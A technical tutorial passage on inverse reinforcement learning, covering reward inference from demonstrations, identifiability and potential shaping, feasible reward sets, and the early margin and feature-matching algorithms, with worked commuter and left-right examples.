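# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from demonstrations, and why learning reward and policy together is unstable

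## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use a record of someone's behaviour to infer what they are trying to achieve. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores each state, or each state and action, and that the person's behaviour appears to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes a reward function as given and searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named two uses for the inverse problem: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

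Suppose a commuter's phone logs the drive to work. The motorway takes 22 minutes, 10 of them in heavy traffic. The back road takes 25 minutes, with 2 in heavy traffic. The commuter chooses the back road four days out of five. The log records every turn but not the reasons for it. Speed alone can't explain the choice, so presumably the commuter dislikes heavy traffic, but we don't know how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid it.

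Google has used inverse reinforcement learning to infer which routes its map users prefer. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust (2026), who describe the work in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, know of no larger published application.

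### The decision problem

Both the forward and the inverse problem use a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker is in a state $s$ (a junction, at a certain time of day) and picks an action $a$ (a road). The dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the score for that step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The person being observed is called the expert, whatever their skill, and the recorded sequences of states and actions are called demonstrations.

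The decision-maker cares about the discounted return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value function is the return a policy can expect from a given state, and the Q function is the same quantity when the first action is fixed in advance:

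$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,\big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

The second equation splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of the next state. For the optimal policy, $V$ in the next state equals the largest Q value available there. The Q function matters because, once the optimal one is known, an agent can act well just by picking the action with the highest Q in the current state (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

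The occupancy measure describes behaviour without any reference to reward. It is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d_{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big], \qquad J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. The second formula multiplies what the commuter does ($d$) by how much each thing is worth ($r$). Inverse reinforcement learning uses data on $d$ to infer $r$.

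One more definition deals with inconsistency. A strictly optimal policy almost always picks the same action in the same state, as Rawat and Rust point out, yet the commuter takes the motorway one day in five. A soft-optimal policy allows for this by making better actions likelier without making them certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}, \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}.$$

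$Q$ is now a soft value, defined by the same recursion as before but with this smoothed $V$ in place of the maximum. The temperature $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choices are. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the policy becomes strictly optimal, and when $\sigma$ is very large, it picks actions at random.

We can now solve the commuter's case by hand. We treat the route as a single decision and assume the reward is minus the total minutes, minus a penalty $w$ for each minute in heavy traffic. The back road then has a reward of $-(25 + 2w)$ and the motorway $-(22 + 10w)$, a difference of $8w - 3$. With $\sigma = 1$, choosing the back road 80 per cent of the time requires $8w - 3 = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, so $w$ is about 0.55. This commuter dislikes a minute in a queue roughly as much as a minute and a half on an open road. The answer depends on these assumptions. A different $\sigma$ gives a different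 $w$, and a strictly optimal driver who took the back road every day would be consistent with any $w$ above 0.375. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and this ambiguity recurs throughout inverse reinforcement learning.

### Reward in, policy out, and the reverse

Rawat and Rust write the forward problem as a mapping from the discount factor, the reward and the dynamics to a policy. The inverse problem is to find a reward that would produce the observed policy under that mapping. The dynamics and the discount factor are usually taken as known. Ng and Russell treated an easier version, in which the observer knows the expert's entire policy, and a more realistic one, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

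Some rewards are easy to write by hand. In chess, a win can be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Driving is harder. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, observe that nobody can easily construct a cost function that reliably produces "comfortable" driving, while almost any driver can demonstrate it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to trade-offs, since a designer may know which things matter but be unable to specify how to weigh them against each other. An agent can also score well on a hand-written reward without behaving as the designer intended. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 racing study by Remonda and colleagues in which agents rewarded for lap time matched human speed but controlled the car quite differently.

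### Copying the actions instead

There is a simpler way to use demonstrations, which is to skip the reward. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, for example by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the $N$ recorded pairs. It needs no dynamics and no trial and error.

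The course notes *Inverse RL* say that supervised learning assumes the test states come from the same distribution as the training states, here the states the expert visited. But when a cloned policy drives the car, its own actions determine which states it visits next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the expert's path, where there is less training data, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car ends up somewhere no expert drove.

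Suppose a clone has a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step and never recovers once it errs. Over 100 steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of leaving the expert's path and spends about 37 steps off it on average. If it recovered immediately after each error, the average would be 1. For small error rates, the average number of steps off the path grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Errors often do less damage in real tasks, since a driver who drifts can usually steer back, but a clone learns to steer back only if the demonstrations include some drifting.

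One fix, an algorithm called DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what they would have done in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. This addresses the cause directly, but it requires an expert who stays available to answer, so a log of past commutes is not enough.

Palan and colleagues tried a different repair, which brings rewards back in. They fitted controllers to noisy demonstrations on simulated linear systems, one of them a randomly generated system with four state variables and two inputs. With few demonstrations, plain fitting sometimes produced a controller that failed to stabilise the system, so its long-run cost was infinite. They then required the fitted policy to be optimal for some quadratic cost function, without specifying which, and the cost was finite in every run. The setting was favourable, since the dynamics were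 linear and known in advance. Still, assuming that the expert was pursuing some goal, without knowing which, made up for a good deal of missing data.

### What a reward is supposed to buy

Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward because it often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. The commuter's $w$ is one number, whereas a policy needs an entry for every junction, hour and destination. But some rewards are not compact, such as Google's, which has 360 million parameters.

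Transfer to new conditions is, I think it fair to say on the evidence, the weightier consideration.

If the council closes the back road for repairs, a clone has no recorded action for the diversion, while someone who knows $w$ can recompute the best route on the new map. Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under this tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Todd and Wolpin (2006) provide stronger support because they tested their prediction against data. They estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behaviour.

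Transfer depends, though, on separating what the driver wants from how the surroundings work. Rawat and Rust warn that if a reward learned from city driving also encodes facts about city traffic, a car that follows it may drive badly on rural roads.

The reward may also be of interest in itself, as a model of the demonstrator. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, give the example of a difficult freeway merge, where recorded trajectories can show how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. An automated car joining the freeway could use that information to predict the other driver's behavior without needing to imitate it.

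### Where the question came from

The question predates the term "reinforcement learning". Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and a problem's constraints and looked for the criterion that led to the policy. They found it in some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal. He answered this completely for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. A stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when its return difference, which is one plus the gain around the feedback loop, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. The constraint in the experiment by Palan and colleagues derives from this result and is named after Kalman.

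Economists came to the problem by studying when to replace bus engines. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Fedor Iskhakov's teaching notebook on the paper, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. Rust's algorithm searched over possible costs in an outer loop. For each candidate, an inner loop solved the full problem of when to replace the engine, and the outer loop kept the costs that made Zurcher's actual decisions most probable.

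Zurcher's choices were not perfectly regular, and Rust attributed this to factors Zurcher could see and the economist could not. Under a particular assumption about how those factors vary, the choice probabilities take the soft-optimal form given above. Machine-learning researchers later reached the same formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. In their version the person's choices are random, whereas in Rust's they only look random because the economist cannot see all the factors behind them.

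Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The task was to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later. They had already encountered the ambiguity problem, and their heuristic was to prefer the reward that most sharply distinguishes the expert's policy from the alternatives.

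### The loop

Rust's nested search contains the pattern that most later methods follow. Rawat and Rust describe it as an outer problem, which looks for the reward, wrapped around an inner one, which solves for the policy. Written out, it goes:

1. Propose a reward function $r$.
2. Compute a policy $\pi$ that is optimal, or soft-optimal, for $r$.
3. Compare $\pi$ with the expert's demonstrations.
4. Revise $r$ to reduce the mismatch, and return to step 2.

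In the commuter example, the loop starts at $w = 0$, so only time counts. The soft-optimal policy then takes the back road on about 5 per cent of days and spends an average of 9.6 minutes a day in heavy traffic. The average in the log is 3.6 minutes, so the loop raises the penalty $w$. At $w = 0.5$, the policy takes the back road on 73 per cent of days and averages 4.2 minutes in heavy traffic, which is still slightly too high. The two averages agree at about $w = 0.55$, the value the algebra gave earlier, and the loop stops.

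Step 3 leaves room for choice. One common yardstick is the imitation gap, the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the current reward:

$$J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \big(d_{\pi_E}(s,a) - d_{\pi}(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. A large gap means that the reward gives credit for something the expert does and the learner doesn't. Other methods compare the totals of chosen features, as the commuter example did with minutes in traffic, or ask how probable the expert's actions are under the learner's policy, or train a classifier to tell the two sets of behaviour apart.

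Step 2 takes the most computation. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a single sweep of the basic solution method takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, and each candidate reward requires many sweeps. This was practical for Rust because he was modeling only one man's decisions about his buses. On larger problems, researchers often improve the policy only a little before changing the reward again, which saves a lot of computation but can make the loop unstable.

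## Which rewards behaviour can and cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning is considered an ill-posed problem because multiple rewards can fit the same behaviour. Even unlimited computing power and unlimited demonstrations from the same setting can't determine which one is correct. Some of these rewards are obviously useless. The more troublesome ones fit perfectly but give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

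### The zero reward always fits

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised every reward that makes a known policy optimal. Suppose the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Number the actions in each state so that the expert always chooses $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action $a$.

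The policy is optimal if no other action has a higher Q value. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the immediate reward $R(s)$ is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. What remains is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$, where $V$ lists the values of the states under the expert's policy. Those values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, and the condition becomes

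$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a,$$

with the inequality holding in every state. That makes $|S|(|A|-1)$ linear inequalities, and $R = 0$ satisfies all of them whatever the expert did, a problem that course slides from Brown University (2024) also flag. If nothing is worth anything, no behaviour is a mistake. Any constant reward passes for the same reason.

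Excluding the zero reward doesn't help much, because if $R$ satisfies the inequalities, so does $R$ divided by a million. If the reward can also depend on the action, another trivial solution assigns 1 to whatever the expert does and 0 to everything else, which only restates the recorded demonstrations.

### What choice frequencies add

A soft-optimal expert is more informative, because how often they pick a worse action depends on how much worse it is. Dividing one choice probability by another cancels the denominator of the soft-optimal formula and leaves

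$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

The commuter's $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ was a difference of this kind. A zero reward no longer fits the commuter's behaviour, because with it the commuter would take each road on half the days.

But the left-hand side gives only differences between Q values in the same state. Adding 7 to every Q value in that state doesn't change the choices. A Q value also combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next, and the frequencies don't determine how much each contributes.

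Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is missing. A reward table has $|S||A|$ entries. The policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. So the observer is short by one number per state, and those numbers can be taken to be the value function. Pick any function $v$ of the state, and there is exactly one reward that makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v$ as its value function:

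$$r_v(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which gives $r = \sigma \log \pi$. The exponentials of $r/\sigma$ are then the choice probabilities, so they sum to one and the soft value of every state is zero. This means $Q = r$, and the soft-optimal formula returns $\pi$. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, and it fits any policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

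For the commuter, it assigns $-0.22$ to the back road and $-1.61$ to the motorway. These values exactly reproduce the commuter's choice of the back road on four days in five, but they don't depend on travel time or queues. So if traffic on the back road tripled, it would still predict the same choices.

### Potential shaping

Two rewards in this family, with different choices of $v$, are related in a simple way. For some function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential,

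$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. Along any trajectory, the discounted additions are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, so every plan from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount.

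*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that potential shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Shaping lowers every Q value in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for the policy by the same factor. Conversely, when the dynamics and discount factor are fixed, two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this converse to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

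For example, suppose that in state X the action "left" leads to L and "right" leads to R, and the episode ends one step later. Going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, regardless of which state follows, and the last step gives 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potential be 5 at R and 0 elsewhere.

Shaping adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the reward for going right and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step out of R. The shaped return is $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$ for going right and still 1 for going left. We therefore can't tell the two rewards apart from this expert's choices, however many we record.

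If we swap where the actions lead, so that left goes to R and right goes to L, the expert still prefers left because its reward is still 1. Under the shaped reward, however, left now earns $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$, while right earns 4.5 with no later deduction to cancel it.

| Where the actions lead | Action | True return | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | left | 1 | 1 |
| Original | right | 0 | 0 |
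| Swapped | left | 1 | −3.5 |
| Swapped | right | 0 | 4.5 |

With $\sigma = 1$, the expert goes left 73 per cent of the time both before and after the swap. An agent trained on the shaped reward also goes left 73 per cent of the time before the swap, but only about once in 3,000 tries afterwards.

In the 1999 version of shaping, the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it is harmless under any dynamics, because the 4.5 would move with R. The problem arises with a learned table of $r(s,a)$, because its entries have the old destinations built in.

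The reward is ambiguous in other ways too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, notes that doubling both the reward and the noise scale $\sigma$ doesn't change the observable behaviour. According to the same review, adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts. For example, a bonus for every junction passed would make a long detour attractive. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour reveals nothing about rewards in situations the expert has no chance of reaching.

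### What narrows the set

Economists usually fix the missing numbers by assumption. They choose one action in each state, the anchor, and treat its reward as known. In Rust's bus model the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the model takes as given. If the anchor action $a_s$ has reward zero, the soft value function satisfies

$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s') - \sigma \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

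$V$ is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution. The log-probability ratios then give all the Q values, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q value gives the reward. The proof requires the expert to choose the anchor with positive probability in every state.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since it rules out no pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption far from innocuous. Both descriptions are right, but the second matters more to anyone who wants to transfer the reward. Suppose an analyst of the left-right example correctly sets the reward for going right to 0 but wrongly believes that leaving R has a reward of $-5$. To explain the expert's choices, the analyst must give left a reward of $-3.5$. The returns are then $-3.5$ for left and $-4.5$ for right, which differ by 1 as they should,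 so the model fits perfectly and nothing in the original data can reveal the mistake. After the swap, the model predicts $-8$ for left and 0 for right, which is wrong.

#### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state, as the adversarial method AIRL does. Immediate rewards then cancel out of the log-probability ratios, which depend only on the values of the next states. Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's policy determines such a reward, up to an added constant, if and only if every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that differs between actions in at least one state.

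For deterministic dynamics, an equivalent test is easier to picture. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is determined if and only if all the states are linked. A delivery van that alternates between a depot and one of several stops fails the test, because the stops are linked to one another through the depot but the depot is not linked to any stop. Adding $c$ to the reward at the depot and subtracting $c/\gamma$ at every stop does not change the van's choices. The same test works with random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as possible next states.

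The assumption that reward depends only on state can also be false. Many policies can't be explained by any state-only reward, and failing to find one is at least a sign that the assumption is wrong. There is no such sign with the left-right expert, because a reward of about 1.11 for being at L explains its original choices perfectly. After the swap, that same reward sends the agent right.

#### A few known features

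The commuter's reward had one unknown, $w$, because we assumed that only minutes and queues mattered. Rawat and Rust describe this approach as common. The analyst writes the reward as a known formula with fewer unknown parameters than the policy has free values. Fewer parameters are not always enough, because two settings of them might still differ only by a shaping term.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether experts' behaviour in two environments determines a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The test uses a matrix that combines the equations linking the two value functions and the feature weights. When no weighting of the features produces a constant reward, the behaviour determines the weights if and only if the matrix has rank $2|S| + d$. When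 some weighting does, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2|S| + d - 1$.

They tried this on a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states and three features: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The rank was 803, as required, and their algorithm recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. Without the features, the corresponding matrix had a rank of 552, but 799 was needed. Identifying the reward therefore depended on the features, which the experimenters knew were the right ones.

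#### Watching the expert somewhere else

These remedies all add assumptions, whereas observing the same expert under different dynamics adds evidence. In the left-right example, if the expert still goes left as often after the swap, they must value going left itself, which rules out the shaped reward. If they switch to going right, they were attracted to L.

Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Two soft-optimal experts share a reward but face dynamics $p_1$ and $p_2$ with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

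$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\, w_1(s') \;=\; w_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\, w_2(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

forces at least one of the functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ to be constant. Otherwise, some non-trivial shaping in the first environment looks exactly like some shaping in the second, and both experts' behaviour is consistent with it.

This is awkward to check directly. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, and showed that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

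$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The $2|S|$ columns correspond to the two unknown value functions. The rank can't be higher than $2|S|-1$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes these policies. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, as the theorem requires. The rank condition also held in a 100-cell grid where the two experts differed only in how often a move took them somewhere other than intended.

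Two experts in the same environment are also enough if they discount the future differently and the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank $|S|-1$. The same rank condition lets a single expert reveal a state-only reward. A known deadline can help in a similar way, since people behave differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay put in the starting state, and every state is at most $d$ moves from it. The observer must also know the expert's policy at every step, what the final state is worth, and that the reward doesn't change over time.

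The theorems assume exact knowledge of the policies and, for the rank test, of the dynamics. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations can still be solvable, but small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. As a safeguard when the dynamics are estimated, Rolland and colleagues require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed the estimation error multiplied by $\sqrt{2|A|}$ and by the larger discount factor.

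If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does, demonstrations from any number of experts cannot determine the full reward. A commuter may love or hate rain, but the road they choose doesn't affect whether it rains, so their choices can't reveal that part of the reward.

### Reporting every compatible reward

If assumptions are risky and extra environments are unavailable, an observer can report the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, called the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe this set for a strictly optimal expert, and the formula for $r_v$ describes it for a soft-optimal one. Anyone who needs a single reward can then choose one explicitly. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a least-squares solution as the reward to estimate.

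Until recently, work on feasible sets mostly relied on having an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that requirement. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far their return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if it respects every bound:

$$\max_{d} \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k.$$

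Here $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the maximum is over all achievable occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to one. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, because otherwise $\varepsilon_k$ would have no fixed meaning.

Demonstrations can narrow the range of possible rewards even when no demonstrator is optimal. In one example, a demonstrator chooses between an action worth $q$ and another worth $1-q$. They pick the first action 80 per cent of the time, with a declared shortfall of at most 0.1 from the best possible average reward. If $q$ were above 0.75, picking the second action 20 per cent of the time would lose more than 0.1 on average. If $q$ were below about 0.44, picking the first action 80 per cent of the time would lose more than 0.1. A second demonstrator, who picks the first action 95 per cent of the time with a shortfall of at most 0.02, narrows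 the range to between about 0.49 and 0.70.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if $\varepsilon_k$ is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. This condition can be demanding. With 1,000 visited pairs and a fifth of the new demonstrator's time spent on new ones, $\varepsilon_k$ must be below 0.0002, although rewards that sum to one are also tiny in a problem of that size.

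Two more theorems bound how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward left in the set. The first shows that this loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has a small declared shortfall. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator whose constraint excludes it and whose declared shortfall is close to the real one. No demonstrator has to be near-optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which two standard methods, maximum entropy and ranking, keep a fixed error even as the first theorem's bound goes to zero. This proves that the methods can fail in this way, but doesn't establish that such failures are common.

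The weak point is the declared bounds, which someone has to supply. A bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while looser bounds are safer but leave a larger set of feasible rewards. A constant reward satisfies every constraint however many demonstrators there are, so a solver that searches for any feasible reward may return a constant one.

### Predictions that survive

Many uses of a reward don't require identifying it exactly. If the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert predict the same behaviour. They also give the same imitation gap, because shaping shifts the expert's and the learner's returns equally when both have the same distribution of starting states.

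Some changes to the problem are safe too. If the council puts a toll on the back road, and we know how much the toll weighs against a minute of driving, we can add it to any of the compatible rewards and get the same prediction, because the rewards still differ by shaping. Removing an option is also safe if the remaining ones lead where they did before, so an observer could predict the effect of closing one of three familiar roads without identifying the reward. Rerouting a road changes the dynamics, like the swap of L and R, and the compatible rewards can then give different predictions.

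Even a reward compatible with two observed experts may not yield the optimal policy in a third environment. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition for when every such reward does. Adding the third environment to the system of equations introduces $|S|$ new unknowns, its value function, and the condition holds exactly when the rank also rises by $|S|$. When it does, watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward.

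One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The wind changes independently of the agent's actions, so the reward can't be fully determined. But with experts from four environments with different wind patterns, every reward compatible with their behaviour led to the optimal policy under any other wind pattern, and adding more experts made no difference. The investment model gave a similar result: observing two firms with slightly different volatility in productivity didn't determine the reward, but it was enough to predict the behaviour of a third firm whose volatility was 15 times the higher of the two.

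Economists have reached a similar position. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that important classes of "what if" questions have the same answer under every reward compatible with the observed behaviour. All of these guarantees assume that the model of how the expert chooses is correct, which is a strong assumption about people. If it is correct, the practical course is to decide which prediction is needed and check whether the compatible rewards agree on it before trying to find the true reward.

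## Early methods: margins, feature matching and Bayesian inference

Training a policy usually requires a single reward, but many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms therefore needed a rule for choosing one, and the earliest rule favoured the reward under which the expert outperformed the alternatives by the largest margin. Researchers soon found that they could often get a good policy without identifying the right reward.

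### A linear programme with a margin

Ng and Russell's inequalities leave a whole set of rewards that make the expert optimal. From that set, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* selects the reward with the largest margin, which is the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one. With the expert's action numbered $a_1$ as before, the method maximises

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \big[ Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a) \big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max},$$

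subject to the inequalities. The Q values are linear in the reward, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The bound $R_{\max}$ is there because otherwise anyone could enlarge the margin by multiplying the reward by a million. The $\lambda$ term favours rewards that are zero in most states.

In the left-right problem from the previous section, the expert always goes left. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. Each unit of positive reward at L, or of negative reward at R, then increases the margin by 0.9 and the penalty on reward size by $\lambda$. The programme returns 1 at L and −1 at R if $\lambda$ is below 0.9, and the zero reward if $\lambda$ is above 0.9. The demonstrations show only that L is better than R, and the analyst's choices of $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ determine everything else.

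For large state spaces, the slides from Brown University describe a version that samples the constraints, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and penalises violations instead of forbidding them. When the dynamics are unknown, the method estimates values from simulated runs. The slides call this last version impractical but an important first step.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that does as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, without having to know that reward. They assume it is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of those features, and they determine its return:

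$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad J_r(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

Suppose a learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. Then

$$|J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)| = |w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi))| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of $w$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The proof does not depend on which $w$ is the true one, so the imitation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every reward of this form, including the expert's. If the features leave out something the expert cares about, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omission.

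The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

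Step 2 is the calculation that a support vector machine performs when it separates two classes of points by the widest possible gap.

The commuter from the first section averages 24.4 minutes a day on the road, 3.6 of them in heavy traffic. Suppose the algorithm starts with the motorway, which takes 22 minutes, 10 of them in heavy traffic. The direction from the motorway to the commuter is $(2.4, -6.4)$, so the first reward adds 2.4 points for every minute of driving and subtracts 6.4 for every minute in heavy traffic. The best policy for this reward is the back road, which takes 25 minutes, 2 of them in heavy traffic. Neither road alone matches the commuter's averages, but choosing the back road each morning with probability 0.8 and the motorway otherwise matches them exactly. The algorithm stops there, even though its reward treats extra driving time as desirable.

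The algorithm used that reward only to find the next policy. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward and that its guarantee depends only on matching the features. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from the learner's policies, with the classifier's score as the "reward".

The number of iterations the algorithm needs grows roughly as $k \log k$. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

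$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

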